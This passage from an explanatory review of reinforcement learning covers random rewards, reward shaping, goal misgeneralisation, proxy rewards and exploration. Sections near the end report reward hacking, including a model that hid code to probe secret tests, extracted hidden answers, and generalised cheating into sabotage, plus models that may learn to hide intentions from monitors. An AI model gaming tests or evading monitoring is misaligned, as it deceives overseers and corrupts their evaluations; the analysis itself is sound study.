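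The second explanation is contamination. If the test problems were in the pretraining text, almost any change to the model might help it recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose the third explanation, that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have few errors to reinforce. They agree that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers, but found that greater certainty alone does not improve the answers. They also report gains where contamination was not an issue.

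Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. With 100 mathematics questions, the Qwen model improved, as in *Spurious Rewards*. With 10,000 questions on many subjects, it gained little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Training on the broad set made OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong mathematical habits, worse at everything the researchers measured. After training on the narrow set, its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on general knowledge fell only from 65% to 62%. Random rewards on a narrow set apparently push a model towards whatever it already does on those questions, which helps only if what it does is mostly right. The narrow set also repeated each question far more often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of repetition.

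### The same answers and rewards for two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of a model's answers can explain these gains. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding selected, more task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The problems were newly generated arithmetic exercises, so neither version could have memorised the test.

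| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the difference must come from the model itself. Mao and colleagues think the later version already had skills it did not yet use reliably, and they propose using random rewards to detect such skills. In a second test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem in front of the tokens, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded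 23%.

The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each, so nearly all of the average gain comes from a single run. Identifying that run also requires an answer key, which supplies the information the random rewards left out. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach through training as an average over random runs, so by their own definition the relevant result is the average gain of 4.5 points rather than the 80%.

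Rewarding correct answers can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in their initial test scores. Two OLMo versions both started at 3.5%, but after training with this reward, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. This outwardly resembles latent learning, since performance before the reward didn't predict how quickly each version would improve. However, the better version had learned from more text rather than by exploring.

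No single explanation covers all these results. Contamination probably accounts for much of the original Qwen gain, but it cannot account for gains on new exercises. Under each explanation, a higher score is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward, unless a random reward fails to produce the same increase. Researchers must also measure the starting score carefully. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

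### Rewards from the model's own answers

A designer without an answer key can use a reward that comes from the model itself, such as its confidence. Confidence can be measured as the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. Unlike curiosity, which rewards an agent most where its predictions fail, this intrinsic reward discourages exploration because the model scores highest by repeating what it was already sure of. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cautions that lowering uncertainty in this way can lead to confident but poor solutions.

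Majority voting is another self-generated reward. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that agrees with the most common one gets a reward of 1. Suppose a model faces three questions with two possible answers each, and answers correctly 60%, 60% and 40% of the time. With large groups of sampled answers, training moves each question towards its majority answer. Accuracy rises to 100% on the first two questions and falls to 0% on the third, so the average improves from 53% to 67%. After that, all answers to a question agree, so every advantage is 0 and learning stops.

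The vote is most reliable when one answer clearly wins. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 64 answers per question from a small Qwen model. Very common answers were mostly correct, and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers of medium frequency could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of false rewards.

In the three-question example, the damage is limited to the third question, but a network uses the same weights for all questions, so reinforcing one wrong answer can change others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers with training on majority votes. With votes, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The votes had been getting less accurate before the fall, because wrong majorities reinforced wrong answers, which produced more wrong majorities. Removing the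 incorrect votes from training kept performance stable. This is good evidence that they caused the fall, but identifying them requires the true answers that voting was supposed to replace.

Shao and colleagues gained 27.1 points on MATH-500 from majority voting, but this is little evidence of how long such training can continue. A model that votes on its own answers gets no outside correction when it is wrong, unlike an agent that predicts what its environment will do.

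### Setting every advantage to 1

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in two phases. In the first phase, the model writes a group of answers, and every answer gets an advantage of 1 without any check, even a vote. Rewards for correct answers come in the second phase. Xiong and colleagues compare the two phases to Tolman's maze before and after the food arrived.

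They measured average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | At the start | Unrewarded | Rewarded | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 43.8% | 45.5% |
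| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

All six models improved without reward and did best with both unrewarded and rewarded phases. Calling this latent learning is questionable, however.

The rats in the empty maze saw where each corridor led. In the mathematics experiments, the model receives only its own output, with no signal about whether its answers are right. It therefore cannot acquire new facts about mathematics and can only change how often it uses what it has already learned.

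When every response receives the same advantage, there is no obvious reason for a model to change. Suppose the unit from the junction maze that fires when the agent goes left does so 80% of the time. With an advantage of 1 on every run, a left turn changes the weight by 0.2 and a right turn changes it by −0.8. Left turns are four times as common, so the average change is 0. In a small group, however, one response may come up more often than expected, and the update then makes it more likely. Over many updates, these chance differences can make a model more one-sided. Clipping may add to this effect, as it may with random rewards.

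Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the change should be for the better. Let π_old be the model that wrote the answers and π_ref a fixed reference model, from which a penalty discourages the trained model from straying. After the update, the probability of each token is the smaller of

(1 + ε)π_old and τπ_ref

where ε is the clipping limit and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem assumes that the better a token is, the higher its probability under π_old relative to π_ref. In other words, the model writing the answers must already favour better tokens than the reference model does. If the two are the same, as they normally are at the start of training, then τ is 1 and the formula returns the model unchanged. The theorem therefore describes how an existing advantage can carry over, but not where it comes from.

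Some of the improvement is probably in how the models present their answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 23.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B solved 26.8%. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at arithmetic. After the unrewarded phase, it solved 64.4%, which seems to be more because it settled into a usable style of answering than because it learned to calculate.

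The timing also differs from that of Blodgett's unfed rats, which improved only a little before they found food. Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled its average during the unrewarded phase, while the benefit over reward alone that appeared after the rewards began was 0.7 points. That benefit depends on a competition with only 30 problems, of which the model solved two more. Without that competition, the sequence would be 0.5 points behind reward alone. Xiong and colleagues also report the best average each model reached, which can make small differences look more reliable than they are. If both phases ran for the full 500 steps they list, the sequence also had twice as much training.

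The researchers also tested models that operate computer and phone screens. On one benchmark, a small Qwen model chose the right type of action in 38.3% of cases before training, 67.3% after the unrewarded phase, 54.7% after training with reward alone, and 68.5% after the unrewarded phase followed by reward. The larger Qwen model gained only 2 points from the unrewarded phase on that benchmark and did worse on some others. The unrewarded phase seems to help most when a model's initial behaviour is erratic, which again suggests that it makes existing behaviour more consistent. Xiong and colleagues used only GRPO and models of up to 8 billion weights, so it is not known whether the gains occur with other methods or larger models.

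### Trying alternatives to an expert's actions

A language model can learn something new without reward if it acts and observes the result. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to shop online, plan trips and use software tools. They began with expert demonstrations, which pair each state with the action an expert took there. At each of these states, the model proposed several other actions and carried them out, and the researchers stored the results. For example, a model that entered an invalid date while booking a flight got an error message that no successful demonstration would contain.

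Two training methods use these observations. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the next state as text, with the same loss as in pretraining, and then learns to imitate the expert. The same weights predict outcomes and choose actions, so no separate world model is needed. In self-reflection, the model compares the outcome of its own action with the outcome of the expert's and explains why the expert's action was better. It then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. For example, if the expert picked a $15 blue shirt and the model picked a $30 red one, the model might explain that the customer had only $20 to spend.

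Zhang and colleagues tested three models in eight environments. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are success rates, except in question answering, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation only | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
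| Trip planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Software functions (BFCLv3) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Question answering with search (SearchQA) | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment, and also did so for the other two models. Next-state prediction helped most where actions had regular effects, as in the online shop. Self-reflection helped most with plans that had to satisfy several conditions. On unfamiliar household tasks, next-state prediction raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar ones.

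One control experiment suggests that the observations were essential. The model trained on explanations of the expert's actions that it had written without trying any alternatives. Its success rate in the online shop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation, whereas explanations based on observed outcomes had raised it to 58.2%. The model in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments also had only its own text to learn from.

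In three of the environments, a program could score the result, so the researchers continued training with GRPO. Models that had tried alternative actions stayed ahead of those that had only imitated, though the gap widened in some cases and narrowed in others. This result is closer to Tolman's idea than the experiment with constant advantages, because the models had learned what their actions lead to and could still benefit from that knowledge once there was a reward.

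This exploration is restricted, however, because the model tried alternative actions only from states the expert had reached. A maze agent trained this way would explore the side corridors along a known route but never find a route of its own. The demonstrations also contain much of the information that a reward would provide, since they show successful behavior.

The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In the online shop, using an eighth of them was enough to beat imitation of the full set, and in the household tasks half was enough. These figures don't count the actions the model had to take, and there could be up to ten times as many stored alternatives as expert actions. The figures also don't show that a model could manage without an expert. When Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO to models that had seen no demonstrations, training was unstable and the results were the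 worst in all three environments.

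## How designed rewards bias what an agent learns

A Qwen model made little progress on a competition problem when rewarded only for the final answer, but mastered it when given partial credit for intermediate steps. Designers add such rewards to many tasks because agents learn slowly from a reward that comes only at the end. But any added reward can also teach the agent something unintended. It may give the wrong behaviour the highest reward, or leave the agent stuck before it learns the right one. Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the goal in training.

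### Paying for progress

Suppose the agent in the junction maze can also walk back from J to S. The food is in L and gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the food, but no penalty for a step away from it.

An agent that goes straight to the food gets 1 for the first step and 2 for the second, so its return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An agent that walks back and forth between S and J gets 1 on every other step:

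1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Pacing is worth almost twice as much as eating, so a good learning algorithm will teach the agent to pace forever. The designer could raise the value of the food, but at J it would have to be worth more than 3.74 to beat turning back, or more than 48.75 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

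Adding rewards to guide learning is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this bonus to every step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

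[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, the last term shrinks to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. The bonus therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same.

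In the maze, let J have a potential of 1 and every other place 0. The step from S to J now earns 0.9, and the step back earns −1. With discounting, the round trip earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. A left turn at J earns −1 from the change in potential and 1 from the food. The direct route has a return of 0.9, as it did without the bonus.

The condition about where runs end matters because if the designer gave room R a potential of 5, the agent would keep 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 of it when a run ended there, and would do better to go to R than to eat. Ng and colleagues also proved that the only other change that is safe in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular maze, but the designer has to know something about that maze to be sure.

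### What a potential does to learning speed

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonus but starts with action values equal to the potentials. The potential is in effect an initial estimate of value, so it can speed up or slow down learning as any other initial estimate would.

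The most helpful potential is the true value of each state. With Φ(S) = 0.9 and Φ(J) = 1, the step to J earns 0, the left turn earns 0 and the right turn earns −1, so the agent finds out about a wrong turn as soon as it takes it. If the designer of the lock with twenty turns knew the combination, a bonus like this would cut the search for the food from about a million attempts on average to 21 at most.

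A badly chosen potential delays the agent's learning, though it doesn't change the best policy. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 1,000 to a dead-end corridor. In Wiewiora's equivalent version, the agent's initial value estimate for the corridor is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.5, each visit halves that estimate, so the agent must visit the corridor ten times before it falls below 1.

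Designers usually have to estimate the potential. Klassen explains that in a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time, they can divide the distance to the goal by 0.8 and make the result negative. A square eight steps away then gets a potential of −10. This method estimates the number of remaining steps well in an open grid, but it can be very inaccurate if walls block the direct path.

### When getting closer leads to a dead end

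In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze whose walls made distance from the goal a misleading measure of progress. Each network's score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its run. They repeatedly copied the highest-scoring networks and made random changes to the copies. The score therefore determined which networks had descendants, much as a reward determines which actions an agent repeats.

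When a robot is scored by how close it ends up to a goal, reaching the goal earns the highest possible score, but the score can make that behaviour hard to find. Suppose a dead end stops 2 metres short of the goal, while the open route first leads 30 metres away from it. A robot that has learned only the first half of the open route scores far worse than one stuck in the dead end, so selection removes it before its descendants can learn the second half. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive.

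They compared it with novelty search, which uses the goal only to recognise when a robot has reached it, and with a third version that assigned scores at random. Novelty search scores each network by the average distance from where its robot stopped to the nearest places where other robots stopped, including some from much earlier in the search. Active pre-training later rewarded agents in a similar way.

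| What the score rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Stopping close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing in particular | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while scoring by distance to the goal needed 56,334. In the hard maze, scoring by distance was no more useful than scoring at random.

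In another test, Lehman and Stanley still measured only how far from the goal each robot stopped, but rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The constant preference for shorter distances was therefore part of the problem. The measurement also loses information, because two robots in opposite corners of the maze can be equally far from the goal.

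Novelty search fails when there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so a robot could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always reach a new place by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. The distance score did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. In the closed maze, a robot had to learn to get around the walls to reach new places, and it needed the same skill to reach the goal.

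The researchers designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the gap between 39 and 3 is little evidence of how often ordinary tasks are deceptive. Getting a two-legged robot to walk was a less contrived test. The robot often falls over when it first begins to swing its legs rhythmically, so a score for distance travelled can penalise the rhythm it needs for walking. Robots walked 4.04 metres on average after novelty search, compared with 2.88 metres after selection for distance, a much smaller advantage than in the maze. Lehman and Stanley also note that novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggest using the novelty score together with a score for the goal.

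### A correct reward and two possible goals

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which is exactly what the designer wants. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end.

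This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues obtained similar results in three other games.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
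| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys open rewarded chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way for keys it didn't need |

A correct reward cannot prevent this, because the agent learns only from the rewards it receives. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" would have produced the same reward on every run, and so the same updates. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

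The junction maze shows how this choice can go wrong. Suppose the food is always in L during training, and the agent estimates the value of entering a room as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 2 for the left room and 0 for the right, and x₂ is 1 if the agent can see food in the room and 0 if it can't. Both weights start at 0. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂. Learning stops at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, where the estimate for L is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the error is 0. If the food now moves to R, the agent values the empty left room at 0.8 and the right room, with the food in plain view, at 0.2. It goes left. As in blocking, one cue has left little error for the other to learn from.

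The remedy is to break the coincidence during training. If the food is sometimes in R, only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 predict every reward, and the errors continue until the weights reach those values. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could later find coins anywhere in the level. In the maze, however, the agent relied on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region. The designer also has to suspect a coincidence before breaking it.

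An agent exploring without rewards would not have this problem, because it would have no goal to get wrong. The problem could arise as soon as someone rewarded the agent for coins at the right end, since that reward would fit both goals equally well.

An agent's success rate can hide its failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it by accident in 55.50% of levels, and the standard agent could have done better just by avoiding monsters and lava more effectively.

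Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. Under their definition, an agent pursues the wrong goal if it earns a low reward in the test and goal-seeking explains its behaviour better than an arbitrary policy does. In a small grid, they calculated how improbable the agent's path was under each explanation, using −log p, where a lower score means a better fit. For an agent that walked to the goal's old position, the score was 14.1 for goal-seeking and 30 for an arbitrary policy. For one that got stuck when its starting point changed, the score was 72 for goal-seeking and 69 for an arbitrary policy. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and becomes impractical in large environments.

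The CoinRun agent had learned two different wrong associations from the same reward and experience. It was an actor-critic, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values used to train the first. The critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not it contained a coin. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 cases.

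### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

A reward that produces good behaviour with one learning algorithm may fail with another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

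The designer sets a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, ranked them by how well the agents performed the actual task, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards.

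| What changed | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, in the five other pairings | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at the first setting also beats it at the second only about 53% or 54% of the time, ignoring ties. Chance differences between runs probably lowered the correlations somewhat, since each ranking used averages of only ten runs. But chance differences don't explain the extreme cases, which Booth and colleagues repeated 1,000 times. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent went without hunger for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99.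 One possible reason is that a constant reward of −1 adds up to −5 at the lower discount and −100 at the higher one, so the agent's values, if they start near 0, have to change much more at the higher discount.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. All the available algorithms could learn from the obvious reward, 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But 97% of the participants added something to it, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

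Most of the experts had ranked the four states by how good each one seemed on its own, whereas the agent adds up the rewards over a run. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The order is sensible, but the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that stays there collects 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, and otherwise it has to walk back to the water, receiving −1 on each step.

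The study also found that 15 of 22 experts had overfitted their rewards, but its criterion for overfitting was easy to meet. An expert counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final choice by 20,000 steps, or 2% of the million-step training run, with any one of three standard algorithms. The 53% figure is firmer evidence because it comes from the best policy for each reward and doesn't depend on how well a particular algorithm learned. Both figures come from one small grid, and it is unclear how far they apply to larger tasks.

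A designer can guard against overfitting by trying a reward with several algorithms and judging the agents by the task itself. Another remedy assumes that designers get rewards right only for the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot that meets lava, which its designer never considered, and drives into it because the reward has an arbitrary value there. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it. The experts' results support the assumption about designers, since 83% of their rewards worked with food and water in neighbouring corners but only 47% worked with the two in opposite corners. These results don't show whether a robot that uses the method behaves better.

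### Stand-ins that fail as agents improve

When designers can't measure what they care about, they often reward a measurable proxy that usually correlates with it, such as the number of steps without hunger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxies for tasks in four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on each. They scored the agents on both the proxy and a "true" reward that the agents had never received.

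In one task, an agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic a little, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway. If an eleventh merges and they all drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the eleventh waits, the others can drive at 30, and the average across all eleven is 300/11 = 27.3. Waiting raises the proxy, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

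With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen little sign of the change. Most of the proxies had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even in the behaviour of the trained agents, so they were not obviously bad. But a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the usual range of behaviour can still diverge from it when training pushes the proxy to an extreme.

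Whether two of the five cases count as failures depends on what one takes to be the true goal. An agent that set restrictions during a simulated epidemic imposed them earlier when it had a larger network, which kept both infections and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes political cost, which the proxy left out. An agent that gave insulin to simulated patients reduced their risk further when it had a larger network, but its treatment cost more. Both agents got worse at what the proxy omitted as they improved on the proxy itself, but neither did anything as perverse as stopping cars to speed up traffic.

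A proxy reward does not always fail when agents become more capable. In the game Riverraid, the researchers used a proxy that rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could destroy it.

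As a remedy, Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people have checked. They measured how often a detector gives a bad agent a higher alarm score than a good one; guessing would score 50%. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the epidemic task, and every detector they listed fell below 60% on at least one task. Such a detector can show that an agent acts differently from the smaller one, but the agent may do so because it has found a better solution.

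### Cheating in language models

Programs that score a language model's code are proxies too. A unit test checks whether code gives the expected outputs, so a model can pass by solving the problem or by finding a way around the test. Training reinforces a workaround just as it would a real solution.

In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns reward hacking can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do harmful things that the reward did not measure, such as trying to sabotage code and cooperating with malicious requests. Side effects like these can arise because the model uses the same weights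 for everything it does.

The same study tested remedies. Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it had to act. A training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the harmful behaviour largely did not spread. What the model learned from a rewarded action apparently depended on how the prompt described that action. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study shows that such a spread is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training.

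In a more recent case, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had trained for release. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

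| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Suppose a model solves one of five long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts, which leaves only two tasks. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement of what the model can do.

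The results are good evidence that the model broke the rules of many tasks, since METR could describe specifically how it did so. The rate of cheating is less certain, because METR could count only the cheating it detected and thinks the prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

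The evaluation doesn't show why the model cheats. Its training may have rewarded similar tricks, as in Anthropic's experiment, or persistence in general. The model may also have become capable enough to find loopholes that earlier models missed. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI says the model is too eager to complete tasks and reads instructions too permissively, which describes the tendency but not its cause. Training can also change a model in ways that have little to do with what a reward measures, as the gains from random rewards showed. Finding the cause would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks, with and without loopholes in the scoring, and comparing how often they cheat on other tasks.

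Penalising a model whenever a monitor finds cheating, including plans to cheat in the model's written reasoning, would make the monitor part of the reward, and the model could then score well by hiding its intentions. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. It also warns that if future models show far less misbehaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

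## Designer choices hidden in unsupervised exploration

Loopholes, bad proxies and misleading coincidences all begin with a reward that someone specified for a task. When there is no such reward, the designer still has to choose the intrinsic reward, the features it uses, the environment and what happens when a run ends, and each of these choices affects what the agent learns.

### The noisy television

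Suppose room R contains a television with a button, and each press shows a random picture. A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction error finds that the reward fades in the rest of the maze but not at the television. If the screen has 10,000 dots, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 for every dot. The squared error is then 0.25 per dot, or 2,500 per press, however often the agent has pressed the button, so the agent maximises its reward by pressing it forever.

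Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in their nine-room maze by adding a television and an action that changed the channel. Curious agents then took far longer to learn the way to the goal, although some reached it consistently after enough training. The researchers had not noticed the problem in their video games and built this maze to produce it, so the test doesn't show how common it is. They point out, however, that a weak network or hidden information can also keep the error high, even when the environment isn't truly random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movements follow the laws of physics but are extremely hard to predict.

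Inverse-dynamics features offer some protection because they keep what helps a network guess the agent's last action. They can leave out a television that flickers by itself, since the flicker is unrelated to what the agent did. But if the picture changes only when the agent presses the button, the change is good evidence of a press, so the features can keep it. Pathak and colleagues note that these features fail when the agent itself is the source of the noise. Researchers still use this case as a test. In *CIG* (2026), agents explore environments where they control when a distracting image changes but not what appears.

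### Disagreement and learning progress

Ensemble disagreement avoids the trap because all the models eventually predict the same average picture. Pathak and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher after a 1 even after training converged, but disagreement among five models fell almost to zero in both cases. In a maze with a television, agents rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal faster than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two groups did about equally well.

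Laskin and colleagues describe disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy-TV problem, but this is true only once the agent has seen enough of the noise. Suppose each model trains on its own random sample of the pictures seen so far. After n presses, the models' averages still differ by chance, and their total disagreement is about 2,500/n, or 25 after 100 presses. Disagreement about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether there is food in L, can be at most 0.25. Disagreement about the television would take about 10,000 presses to fall to that level.

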